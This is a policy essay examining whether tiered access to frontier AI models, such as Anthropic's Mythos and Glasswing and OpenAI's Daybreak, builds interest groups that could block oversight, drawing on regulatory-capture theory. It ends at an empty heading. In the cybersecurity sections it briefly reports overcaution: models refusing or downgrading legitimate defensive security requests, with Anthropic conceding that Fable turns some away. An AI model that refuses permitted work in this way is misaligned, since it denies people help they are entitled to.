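# Does Tiered Access to Frontier AI Create Constituencies That Block Oversight?

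## What tiered access is and who grants it

Tiered access to artificial intelligence (AI) means giving different users different models, access dates or safeguards. Leading US developers now release their strongest systems this way. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5.1 on general sale at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Tokens are the fragments of text that language models read and write. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 the same day, but for the time being offered it only to "a set of US organizations". *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the two as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anthropic's technical report on the release, the *System Card* (2026), says they share identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A member of the public and a vetted biologist were therefore using the same trained system, but with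 fewer filters for the biologist.

An organisation with privileged access (an "access holder") has an advantage over its competitors that it could lose, so it has a reason to care who decides which organisations get access. If enough access holders defend the arrangement together, they might also resist attempts by a legislature or regulator to oversee AI developers, and the worry about tiered access is that they would succeed. How serious this worry is depends first on what the privilege consists of, who can grant it and who can revoke it.

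### What differs between tiers

Access tiers can differ in which model users get and when they get it. OpenAI trains separate models for security specialists, and it released GPT-5.6-Cyber only to approved users in August 2026. In November, it gave a small number of approved customers GPT-6 Cyber first, because of fears that it could make cyberattacks much more powerful in the wrong hands (Shao 2026, "OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm", *Fortune*).

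The tiers differ most in what the model will refuse. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives figures for Daybreak, OpenAI's access program for security work. The ordinary model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of a set of advanced requests, such as chaining several software flaws into a working attack. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, removes the outer filters that screen requests, but its rate was only 2.0% because the model itself still refuses the riskiest ones. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI reserves for the upper tier, Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. OpenAI designed this test, which measures compliance more than skill. On another OpenAI test, which scores how well a model finds and reports flaws, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol.

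Anthropic sets the boundary between tiers differently. Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities in source code, but it passes requests to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) to the company's generally less capable Opus models. It does the same with research questions in the life sciences. Outside these fields, access to Mythos adds little. In September, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on a coding test and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. For the versions that followed in November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a test of scientific research tasks. An accountant gains almost nothing from Mythos, while someone paid to break into systems with the owners' permission gains a lot, so any group that forms around this access starts out narrow.

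Developers also set different usage limits and data retention terms for different users. OpenAI caps requests and tokens per minute so that one heavy user does not slow down the rest, and it raises the caps as customers move up its usage tiers. Under the terms on its *Covered Models* page, Anthropic by default stores prompts and answers from its most capable models for at least 30 days, because some misuse is visible only across many requests. It stores nothing for certain eligible customers, but reserves the right to modify or withdraw this exception.

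### Who decides

OpenAI decides Daybreak applications itself. It weighs the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", criteria that leave much to its judgement.

A government can overrule such choices. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic on June 12, 2026 to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the versions then current. The company suspended access for all customers to be sure of complying. A developer and a government can also decide together. Anthropic enrolled the first life scientists for Mythos 5.1 in partnership with the US government, and was coordinating with it on opening the model to more organisations in the US and abroad.

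RUSI is less concerned about tiers themselves than about who sets them, "on what published criteria, and with what recourse" for those denied access. These accountability questions are a fair test of each of the main arrangements, of which there are roughly four.

### Four kinds of arrangement

A trusted-access program gives vetted users capabilities that a developer withholds from the public. OpenAI piloted Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, and Anthropic followed in April with Project Glasswing, which began with a list of companies including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations could apply for Mythos through two verification programs, one for security and one for the life sciences. Vetted users pay no premium, since Mythos 5.2 costs the same per token as Fable 5.2. Every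 customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can also use Mythos indirectly through Claude Security, a product that scans software for flaws and suggests repairs.

Access to enterprise tiers depends mainly on a customer's budget. OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* lets large customers buy capacity in advance that stays available when demand peaks. A firm might reserve $2 of use per minute for one model, and any use above that runs at the normal rate without the guarantee. Enterprise terms also cover data. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers on a system that lets a company keep its monitoring data in its own cloud storage.

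In government partnerships, the state may be a user, a gatekeeper or both. An executive order of early June 2026 provides for developers to voluntarily show the US government certain new models before anyone else sees them. Trusted partners, which are organisations chosen with the US government's involvement, may then use a new model before its general release. The threshold at which the order covers a model is classified, so this arrangement fails RUSI's test on published criteria. RUSI suggests that developers have their own reasons to cooperate, because closeness to the security establishment can help them win contracts.

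The last arrangement is early access for testers, outside organisations that look for dangers before a release. One such tester, METR, examined the model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 for its ability to speed up AI research. Anthropic gives outside evaluators several versions of a model, including some without the training that makes it decline harmful requests, so a tester may use a less restricted model than any customer can. Nobody has settled how much access a tester needs. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate access" but does not define the term.

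### Why developers hold models back

The case for tiers is strongest in computer security, where defenders and attackers use the same skills. Early access lets defenders patch flaws before attackers exploit them. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to study V8, the component of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and found two unknown flaws that an attacker could have combined. It reported them to Google, which issued a fix. If everyone had received the model on the same day, an attacker might have found the flaws first.

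Misuse is hard to detect from requests alone. As OpenAI pointed out in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), a prompt such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" can come from a maintainer or a thief. Developers therefore consider who is asking, because the alternative, a blanket filter, gets in the way of honest work. Many defenders were running into high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). That same month, OpenAI delayed the release of its Astra model because it had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests.

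Two other reasons for restricting access are more commercial. The first is that computing power is scarce, so at busy times some users wait and others pay for priority. The second is distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, often through thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic calls this a safety risk because the copy may lack safeguards. With Fable 5.1, it blocked one common technique for new accounts but, for now, not for existing ones. Distillation also threatens revenue, and when a restriction serves both safety and profit, outsiders have trouble telling how much of it is motivated by safety. Some observers took the first Mythos launch for a publicity stunt, though the practice of limiting access is older than the current market. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, citing the danger of disinformation.

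### Will access become scarcer?

In *Cut Off* (May 2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht argued that these pressures reinforce one another and will make access to the best models scarce. A software firm can serve another customer for almost nothing, but each additional token an AI developer supplies takes computing power away from someone else. Would-be buyers therefore have little bargaining power to set against worries about security or copying. Developers cannot tolerate copying if they have only six months to earn back their research costs before an imitation appears. Once the US government has a formal say over releases, Leicht expects it to eventually use that say as leverage in disputes unrelated to safety, such as trade talks.

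Leicht pictures security agencies getting a new model first, followed by trusted defenders and then firms that pass demanding identity checks. Everyone else gets the model last, mostly inside finished products, and by then the next model is already being released in the same order.

Six months later, Leicht's forecast looks good on the government's role but poor on price. The export order followed within weeks, and Claude Security is the sort of finished product Leicht had in mind. But Leicht also said a second Mythos would not be cheaper than the first, and it was. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for the April preview, while Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40. Price per token is an imperfect measure because one model may use more tokens than another for the same job, but a two-thirds drop is hard to reconcile with worsening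 scarcity. The public also got access soon, in June, when Anthropic put Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with added safeguards, on general release.

Open-weight models pose a more basic problem for the argument. Anyone can download and run them, so no developer can limit them to a list of approved users. In February, OpenAI expected that many models with strong security skills, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. RUSI judged in the summer that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed sharply and that some open releases were approaching the frontier in security tests, although closed models were still better at the deepest reasoning about exploits. If a free model catches up with Mythos within months, those with access to Mythos have little advantage to defend.

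Leicht concedes that any given capability soon gets cheap, but argues that companies and defenders face rivals and attackers who use the best current tools, so cheap access to last year's model helps them little. The release record gives this argument some support. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview through versions 5 and 5.1 to 5.2 between April and November. Open models can reduce the value of each version, but a place on the access list also brings the next one, so an organisation could reasonably fight for that place even if it cared little about the current model.

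### Oversight, constituencies and blocking coalitions

Oversight means checks on developers or users by a body that can demand information, run tests, impose conditions or penalise. For example, the European Union's AI Office may, under the EU's AI Act, demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models, using independent experts if it wishes.

A constituency is a group that shares a stake in a policy and acts politically to protect it, as retired Americans do for Social Security, the federal pension. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic's business customers objected to the 30-day storage of their data, and that in September the company gave eligible customers a way to avoid it. These customers shared a stake but were not acting as a constituency, because they were pressing a supplier and no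 public policy was at issue.

A blocking coalition is a set of groups that together stop or delay a rule that would otherwise have taken effect, or make it ineffective. Leicht imagines allied countries hosting American data centres in return for guaranteed access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. If the US government then tried to cut those countries off, it would face "an angry lobby of domestic tech companies" that had already invested abroad. If the lobby won, it would be a blocking coalition, but it would have blocked a limit on access, which is nearly the opposite of protecting a privilege.

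A company can want access without organising to keep it, organise without opposing any rule, and oppose a rule without stopping it, although these are easy to confuse.

A tier can also be a form of oversight. OpenAI verifies the identity of Daybreak users, monitors them, restricts what they may do and requires legal attestations from them. Since September 2026, individual users have also needed a hardware security key. These measures check the users, not OpenAI. The US government's early access to new models does check developers, under a threshold that is not public. A security firm might welcome Daybreak's identity checks, object to a government veto over its supplier's releases and have no view on the EU's AI Office, so calling it "for" or "against" oversight is meaningless without naming the rule.

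## How partial access could build a coalition against oversight

Tiered access leads to a blocked rule only if six things happen in order. Access has to be worth something to those who have it. They have to make investments that depend on it, such as hiring staff or designing products, and then organise to protect it. Someone has to propose a rule that threatens the value of that access. Those who have access must then oppose the rule, and their opposition has to decide the outcome. Even if each step had an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the whole sequence would happen only about a quarter of the time.

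The theory behind these steps is older than modern AI and comes from studies of farmers, oil refiners and pensioners.

### Why access is worth defending

A privilege is worth more when fewer people share it. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler gave the example of the quotas that then limited US oil imports. The quotas cost Americans $5 billion a year or more in higher prices, and Stigler estimated that the industry would have been equally satisfied with $2.5 billion in cash. Refiners preferred quotas because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refiner. Stigler proposed that any industry with enough political power will use the state to keep newcomers out. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airlines since its creation in 1938.

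A place on a list of approved AI users is more like a quota than like cash. It loses value when the list grows or when the developer releases the model to everyone, and either can happen within months. Unlike a quota, though, it may not have a state enforcing it, and only a state can forbid competitors to operate. A developer that turns a customer away cannot stop another developer from serving it, so Stigler's argument applies better to the US government's trusted partners than to a developer's own program such as Daybreak.

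Holders have more to lose once they have built something on their access. The political scientist Paul Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, treated this as a form of policy feedback, in which an existing policy shapes later policy by changing who organises and what they want. He gave the example of Social Security. Today's workers pay the pensions of current retirees, so a switch to private savings would make one generation pay for both its parents' retirement and its own. Ronald Reagan could not overcome this obstacle. Margaret Thatcher did move Britain toward private pensions, because its earnings-related scheme had not had time to mature.

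Pierson, drawing on the economist Brian Arthur, lists conditions that make a choice hard to reverse: high set-up costs, skills that improve with use, benefits from doing what others do, and a general expectation that the choice will last. Old power plants that were exempt from pollution rules for new ones are an obvious case of high set-up costs. AI access only partly meets these conditions. A bank that reorganises its security work around Mythos has paid to set it up, but much of what its staff have learned would probably carry over to GPT-6 Cyber. Anyone who knows that the supplier can withdraw their access also has a reason not to depend on it.

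Pierson admitted that nobody knew how common such feedback was, because the evidence came only from cases where it had occurred. Pierson's reasoning suggests that small early advantages should matter most where interest groups are not yet established, which describes AI access in 2026 fairly well.

### Who organises

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why people who share an interest often do nothing about it. Someone who lobbies for a group bears the cost but receives only a share of the benefit, and would receive the same share if others did the work. In a small group, one member may stand to gain more than the whole campaign costs, and so have a reason to pay for it alone. Olson called such a group "privileged". An "intermediate" group has no such member but is small enough for the others to notice when someone stops contributing, so it may or may not organise.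 In a "latent" group, such as consumers or taxpayers, nobody notices one person's contribution. Olson expected such a group to do nothing unless somebody coerced its members or offered them a separate reward for taking part.

Elinor Ostrom noted that this claim soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Olson thought the theory was not particularly useful for studying religious or philanthropic organisations. A donor-funded group that campaigns for AI safety would be a philanthropic organisation, so the public may have more people speaking for it than the theory implies.

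The American Farm Bureau, as Olson describes it, began with something close to an access tier. From 1914 the federal government helped to pay for county agents, who taught farmers better methods. Many states would fund an agent only where farmers had formed an association, and the association's members had priority for the agent's time. The associations formed a national federation in 1919, which had 466,000 members by 1921 and helped to create a powerful farm bloc. Critics then objected that public money was supporting a pressure group, and a new agreement limited what agents could do for members alone. By 1933 membership had fallen to 163,000, even though the Farm Bureau was winning legislation that farmers liked. In Olson's view, farmers had joined more for the service than for the lobbying. A preferential service can thus create a lobby as a by-product, but the lobby may shrink when the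 preference ends.

Businesses organise more easily than farmers because most industries contain few firms. Of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members, and the median membership was between 24 and 50. If a few dozen companies with early access to the same model formed a lobby, it would be about the size of a typical association in that industry.

Such companies would be ambivalent about newcomers, who would add to their competition but also to their lobbying strength. Olson saw the same ambivalence in trade unions, which called for working-class solidarity while using apprenticeship rules to keep workers out of particular trades. Holders may also leave the lobbying to the developer, which has far more at stake than any of them. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. If it applies here, most of the lobbying over access will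 come from Anthropic or OpenAI, and the holders will do little beyond adding their names in support.

### When a rule threatens access

Whether holders oppose a rule depends on what they would lose under it. The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many, and expected a different kind of politics in each case. The table takes its American examples from Stanford GSB's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001) and adds a hypothetical measure on AI access to each.

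| Kind of politics | Who gains | Who pays | American example | Imaginary AI measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | A few | Many | Rivers and harbours projects | The government reserves a new model for 50 organisations |
| Entrepreneurial | Many | A few | Closing loopholes | Holders must pay for audits of how they use the model |
| Interest-group | A few | A few | Telecommunications | The government opens the model to the holders' competitors |
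| Majoritarian | Many | Many | Welfare increases | Taxpayers fund safety tests of all new models |

A tier can begin quietly, as client politics, because nobody outside it loses enough to complain. The danger to oversight is greatest in entrepreneurial politics, where a rule would benefit many people, but each of them too little to fight for it. Such a rule usually needs a determined politician or campaigner, the "entrepreneur" in the name.

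Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, pointed out that Wilson's scheme classifies changes in policy. Tiered access therefore has no single place in the scheme, and each proposed rule needs its own assessment. Wilson did not expect industry to win every time. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he thought the prevailing economic theories of regulation were misguided and sent students to study how government agencies actually behaved. The resulting book covered nine regulatory programs, but James DeLong noted in his review, *Models of Regulation*, that Wilson had not chosen them systematically. The book shows that all these kinds of politics exist but provides little evidence of how often each occurs.

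### Whether opposition succeeds

Stigler's article "The Theory of Economic Regulation" is best known for the claim that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Voters do not find it worthwhile to learn about a policy that costs each of them a few dollars, while the industry that gains from it will work to unseat politicians who oppose it. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, observed that the article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", but it became the standard reference for the idea. According to an essay in ProMarket fifty years later, Stigler "overclaims". His evidence was modest. In one test of whether larger and more urban occupations had won licensing laws earlier, more than half of the estimated effects were not statistically significant.

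Sam Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, turned Stigler's argument into a mathematical model and reached a less absolute conclusion. A regulator chooses a group of n people to favour, out of N voters, and tries to maximise a majority:

M = n·f − (N − n)·h

Here f is the probability that a favoured person supports the regulator, and h is the probability that anyone else opposes. Support rises with the net benefit to each member of the group, which is

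g = (T − K − C) / n

where T is the money the regulator transfers to the group, K is what the group spends on campaigning and on calming its opponents, and C is what it costs the group to organise. Opposition rises with the tax rate on everyone else, and falls as the group spends more on persuading them.

A regulator who wants votes raises the tax until a further increase would lose as much support as it gained. This tax is always lower than the one that would raise the most money, which the group would choose for itself. Near that maximum, a slightly lower tax costs the group almost nothing but still reduces opposition. Peltzman also showed that the regulator gains support by treating people within each group differently. Some consumers may get a subsidised price, and some producers may pay a tax even if most producers benefit.

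If governments behave this way, they will rarely give access holders everything they want. They are more likely to admit some of the excluded firms or pass a rule with an exemption. A successful blocking coalition may therefore weaken a rule rather than defeat it, which is harder to detect.

Olson also thought that business has less power over questions that divide a nation, because it faces other organised groups there. Single industries had won tariffs and tax loopholes, but business as a whole had failed to stop progressive taxation or the growth of social welfare. Access holders should therefore do better in a technical dispute over who counts as a trusted partner than in a public argument over whether to license AI developers.

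### An invented example

Suppose 50 organisations have early access to a frontier model and each gains $20 million a year from it, or $1 billion in total. Congress considers a rule that would require an independent body to test every model before the developer releases it to all customers at once. The rule would end the 50 organisations' advantage. It would also make 300 million people safer, which is worth $4 a year to each of them, or $1.2 billion in total. The public would gain $200 million a year more than the organisations would lose.

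A campaign against the rule costs $5 million and improves the chance of defeating it by ten percentage points. That improvement is worth 10% of $20 million, or $2 million, to each holder, so none would pay for the campaign alone, but three could split the cost and come out ahead. If all 50 contributed, each would pay $100,000. The holders are an intermediate group in Olson's terms, and they are likely to organise. For a member of the public, the same change in the rule's chances is worth 40 cents, too little to justify the time it takes to find out that the rule exists. The holders probably win, although they have less at stake overall than the public.

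If the developer has also left out 1,000 firms, and each loses $2 million a year to rivals with access, their combined loss is $2 billion a year, twice what the holders gain. The rule would end these losses as well. A campaign for the rule, with the same cost and effect, would be worth $200,000 to each firm, so at least 25 firms would have to contribute to cover the cost. Each would be tempted to let the others pay. But many would already belong to trade associations, and Olson noted that a group organised for another purpose has already done much of the work of organising.

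The excluded firms are also unlikely to lose equal amounts. If ten large firms bear half of the losses, each loses $100 million a year, and any one of them would gain $10 million on average from a campaign that costs $5 million. The excluded firms are then a privileged group, because at least one member has reason to pay for the campaign alone. Wilson would call the fight interest-group politics, and the holders could easily lose it.

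The developer or the government could respond by giving those ten firms access. The firms most able to lead the opposition would then have a reason to defend the tier. If nothing else changed, the remaining 990 firms would still lose about $1 billion a year in total. That equals the original holders' stake, but it is spread over about twenty times as many firms, at only about $1 million each. A gatekeeper can therefore protect a tier by admitting a few of its strongest opponents, which would be impossible if the tier were closed to new firms. This may be the best reason to worry about partial access in particular.

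The answer changes again if the rule leaves the tier in place. Suppose it only makes each holder spend $5 million a year on audits, while the public gains the same $1.2 billion. The holders now lose $250 million instead of $1 billion in total, so the rule looks better overall. But the excluded firms gain nothing from it and don't campaign for it. Each holder has less to gain from defeating the rule, and ten of them would have to share the cost of a campaign to break even, but they face no organised opponent. A moderate rule can be easier to block than a drastic one because it has fewer well-funded supporters.

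### What else could happen

The strongest political pressure may come from those excluded from a tier rather than those in it. Stigler argued that a cohesive group that a law would harm can "weaken, delay, or prevent" it, and had some evidence for this from veterinarians, whose customers were mostly livestock farmers. States with many livestock relative to their rural population licensed veterinarians later. Pierson described a similar reaction to the American regulations of the early 1970s, which applied to many industries at once and prompted companies to form or revive organisations such as the Business Roundtable. On this view, excluded firms and countries will be the loudest in disputes over AI access, and they will demand a place in the tier. They might support an oversight rule that let them in, but would have little reason to care about one that did not.

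Holders might also welcome strict rules. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle recalled reviewing proposed federal regulations in the 1970s and finding that industry representatives did not always oppose costly ones. Some even feared that economists would succeed in getting rid of the rules. Yandle compared this with laws that close bars on Sundays, which Baptists support on moral grounds and bootleggers support because they sell more illegal liquor when bars are shut. The moral argument gives politicians a respectable reason to pass a law that also enriches bootleggers.

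An AI company with a large compliance department could play the bootlegger by backing expensive security requirements that smaller rivals cannot meet, alongside campaigners who sincerely want those requirements for safety. Peltzman later argued that large firms bear the costs of rules such as drug approval and the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms far more easily than small firms, even where the rules do some good (Conversable Economist, *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). If access holders act this way, they will strengthen oversight, or at least the parts of it that apply to others.

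In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called the theory "perhaps novel but crude", but it does explain why such alliances break up. AT&T lost some interest in its protected telephone monopoly once microwave and satellite technology offered better opportunities outside it. An access holder may similarly stop defending its tier once an open-weight model can do the same work.

A third possibility is that holders stay silent. Pierson wrote that some governments brought business associations and unions into their decisions in exchange for acquiescence. AI access holders have a further reason for caution, because the supplier or the government can revoke their access. Because the group is small, a gatekeeper can see who is causing trouble as easily as members can see who is helping. Observers can't tell from silence alone whether holders are afraid or indifferent. But if firms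 with revocable access kept quiet about a rule while similar firms with long contracts objected to it, that would suggest fear.

### Four tests

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argued that scholars far too often treat a company's benefit from a policy as proof that the company obtained it. They define capture as a process that repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward the interests of the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. Proving capture requires an account of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong, evidence that policy moved away from that interest, and evidence that the industry pushed deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. Evidence that the industry had a motive is not sufficient.

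Most of the classic theory of regulatory capture concerned industries that obtain rules to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss added "corrosive capture", in which firms weaken the rules that bind them. Blocking AI oversight could be a case of this, but a coalition can also block a bad rule, or persuade legislators openly and honestly, without capturing anybody. Access holders deserve the blame or credit for a blocked rule only if the evidence meets four conditions.

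If a company opposed AI regulation before it joined an access program, the program did not cause its opposition. The best evidence of whether access changed a company's position is a dated public statement from before the decision to admit it and another from after. Even a change between the two may mislead, since a company could soften its views while applying in order to be chosen.

Comparing organisations that have access with similar ones that don't can help show whether access affects their support for oversight. Suppose support for a rule falls from 60% to 40% among banks in an access program, and from 60% to 45% among comparable banks outside it. Access can explain about five points of the 20-point fall, and something else explains the other 15. The comparison works only if the two groups are otherwise alike, and they may not be, because developers do not choose their partners at random.

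People can object to losing access to a model without opposing oversight. The June 2026 open letter about the export order, for example, came after the government had cut users off from a model, and someone who objects to that may not object to safety tests or disclosure duties. People with access oppose oversight, in the sense used here, when they resist a check on a developer or its users that would leave their access intact, or when they resist a check because it would reduce their advantage.

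The hardest question to answer is whether the outcome would have been different without the access holders. Carpenter and Moss warned that policies can stay unchanged because of inertia, the Senate filibuster, a presidential veto or public opinion, and in AI the developers also lobby. If a bill was already short of votes, a letter from fifty companies did not defeat it. The case for the holders' influence would be much stronger if an official had supported the bill, met with them, and then put their wording into an amendment.

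## The vetted cybersecurity programs at Anthropic and OpenAI

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to about 50 organisations of its choosing through a program called Project Glasswing and did not sell to the public. Two months earlier, OpenAI had begun to loosen restrictions for security workers who verified their identity. By Olson's reasoning, the organisations in Glasswing should find it easier to campaign together than thousands of verified individuals would, because they are few enough to notice which of them is not contributing.

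### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners. Three are large cloud providers (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), four are hardware makers (NVIDIA, Cisco, Broadcom and Apple), and two are security firms (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike). The other two are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. JPMorganChase was the only bank Anthropic named, but a source told Reuters that Bank of America had been a member from the start (Reuters' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* (2026)).

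Partners were to use the model for defensive work, and Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry. It also set aside up to $100 million in credits to subsidise partners' use of the model. Split evenly among 50 organisations, the full amount would give each $2 million, enough for 16 billion output tokens at the preview's price.

By May 22, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software, according to Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, a publicly available model.

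Fixing flaws was harder than finding them. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. It had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. Part of the gap was due to timing, because maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But several told Anthropic they were short of people, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

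On June 2, Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Many were in industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water and health care. The rough criterion for choosing them, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), was that a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. For most of the new partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It had consulted existing partners and the US government, among others, about the expansion. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly received access too (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026)). A week later, BT became the first British company to say publicly that it had joined (Hale's *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic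 Project Glasswing* (2026)).

Glasswing continued after the US export order that interrupted access in June. In August, Anthropic was still adding operators of critical infrastructure in collaboration with the US government, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Organisations no longer need an invitation to use Mythos, because in October the company let them apply through its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously covered only weaker models. The program has three tiers, whose terms appear in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

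| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, confirming suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-ins, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on power grids or interbank transfer systems | Organisations | 25 | None, because the US government takes part in each review |

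### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic said in April that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it released Fable 5 to the public less than three months later. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differed only in their safeguards, as did the later pairs.

When Fable 5 launched in June, it passed flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, a test of how well models develop exploits, Opus 4.8 scored 40% and Mythos 5 scored 78% (The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). So an honest defender outside the program could get an answer from a much weaker model, or no answer, because Opus has its own safeguards. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that Fable would turn away some legitimate security work. Fable 5.2 still sends most flagged security questions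 to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

Since then, the filters have come to matter more than the choice of model. On one of Anthropic's tests of cyberattack skills, Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%, while Opus 5.5, which anyone can buy, scored 67.6% once Anthropic had removed its safeguards. Mythos 5.2 later scored 76.3%, Anthropic reported in November. Until then, a vetted user with an unfiltered Opus 5.5 would have had a stronger tool than the restricted Mythos 5.1 of September. This helps explain why the verification program now covers Opus and Sonnet, Anthropic's less expensive lines, as well as Mythos. The privilege can also outlast any particular model, because each new public release comes with filters that only approved users can have lifted.

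Anthropic has a smaller equivalent for biology. In June, it planned to give selected researchers Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its security safeguards still in place. This plan became the Life Sciences Verification Program, which researchers can now apply to join. The gain from the newest model is smaller in biology than in security. On a protein design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6%.

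### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI's February pilot had two levels. Individuals who passed an automated identity check met fewer refusals in security work, while the most permissive models were available by invitation only. On April 14, a week after the Glasswing launch, OpenAI expanded the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less and to help analyse software without the source code. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI rejected the idea that it should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", preferring objective criteria and automated checks.

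OpenAI did not apply this principle to its most permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which went first to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Individuals could verify themselves online, but companies had to apply through an OpenAI account representative (SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026)).

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates what each access level allowed in May. When an ordinary user asked for a working attack on a published flaw in a common web framework, GPT-5.5 refused. For a verified defender, it wrote the attack and a vulnerable test server to try it on, but still refused to run the attack against a live system. That required GPT-5.5-Cyber.

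The Daybreak program followed that month, and in August OpenAI added the Blue and Red tiers and expanded its scheme for partners. Accenture, IBM, PwC, CrowdStrike and others may build the restricted models into services they sell. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), access to the model stays with the partner and does not pass to its customer. Mboizi (2026) reported in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* that OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access and support over six months in September. Local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers are among those who can register for help.

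### Invitation and verification

Inviting companies makes sense when time is short. If a few companies maintain the software that most people use, giving them the model first protects the most people per organisation admitted. But the developer must already know which organisations matter, and it will tend to think of the companies it deals with. Eight of Glasswing's eleven outside launch partners also appear in OpenAI's security announcements or sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services.

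Verification reaches people whom nobody would have thought to invite, but an identity check only establishes who an applicant is and is little evidence of whether their work protects anyone. The stricter tiers also require paperwork that a large company already has. An in-house team applying for Red Team Access can submit its employer's annual report or a security certificate. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation needs a business registration at least one year old, two certified testers, public information about its services, and recent evidence of its work. These demands are not extreme, and security companies do get in by application, as ArmorCode did in August (Lagonsin, 2026, *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*).

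The two programs share many of their most prominent members. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 companies that had joined its program by April 16. At least ten of them, including JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Cisco and Cloudflare, also had access to Mythos that spring. OpenAI's thousands of verified people therefore include a small group similar to Anthropic's 50 invited organisations, so the programs differ less than their sizes suggest. The firms in both programs are well placed to organise, but they have less reason to, because a company with two suppliers loses less if either one withdraws its access.

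### What the excluded parties wanted

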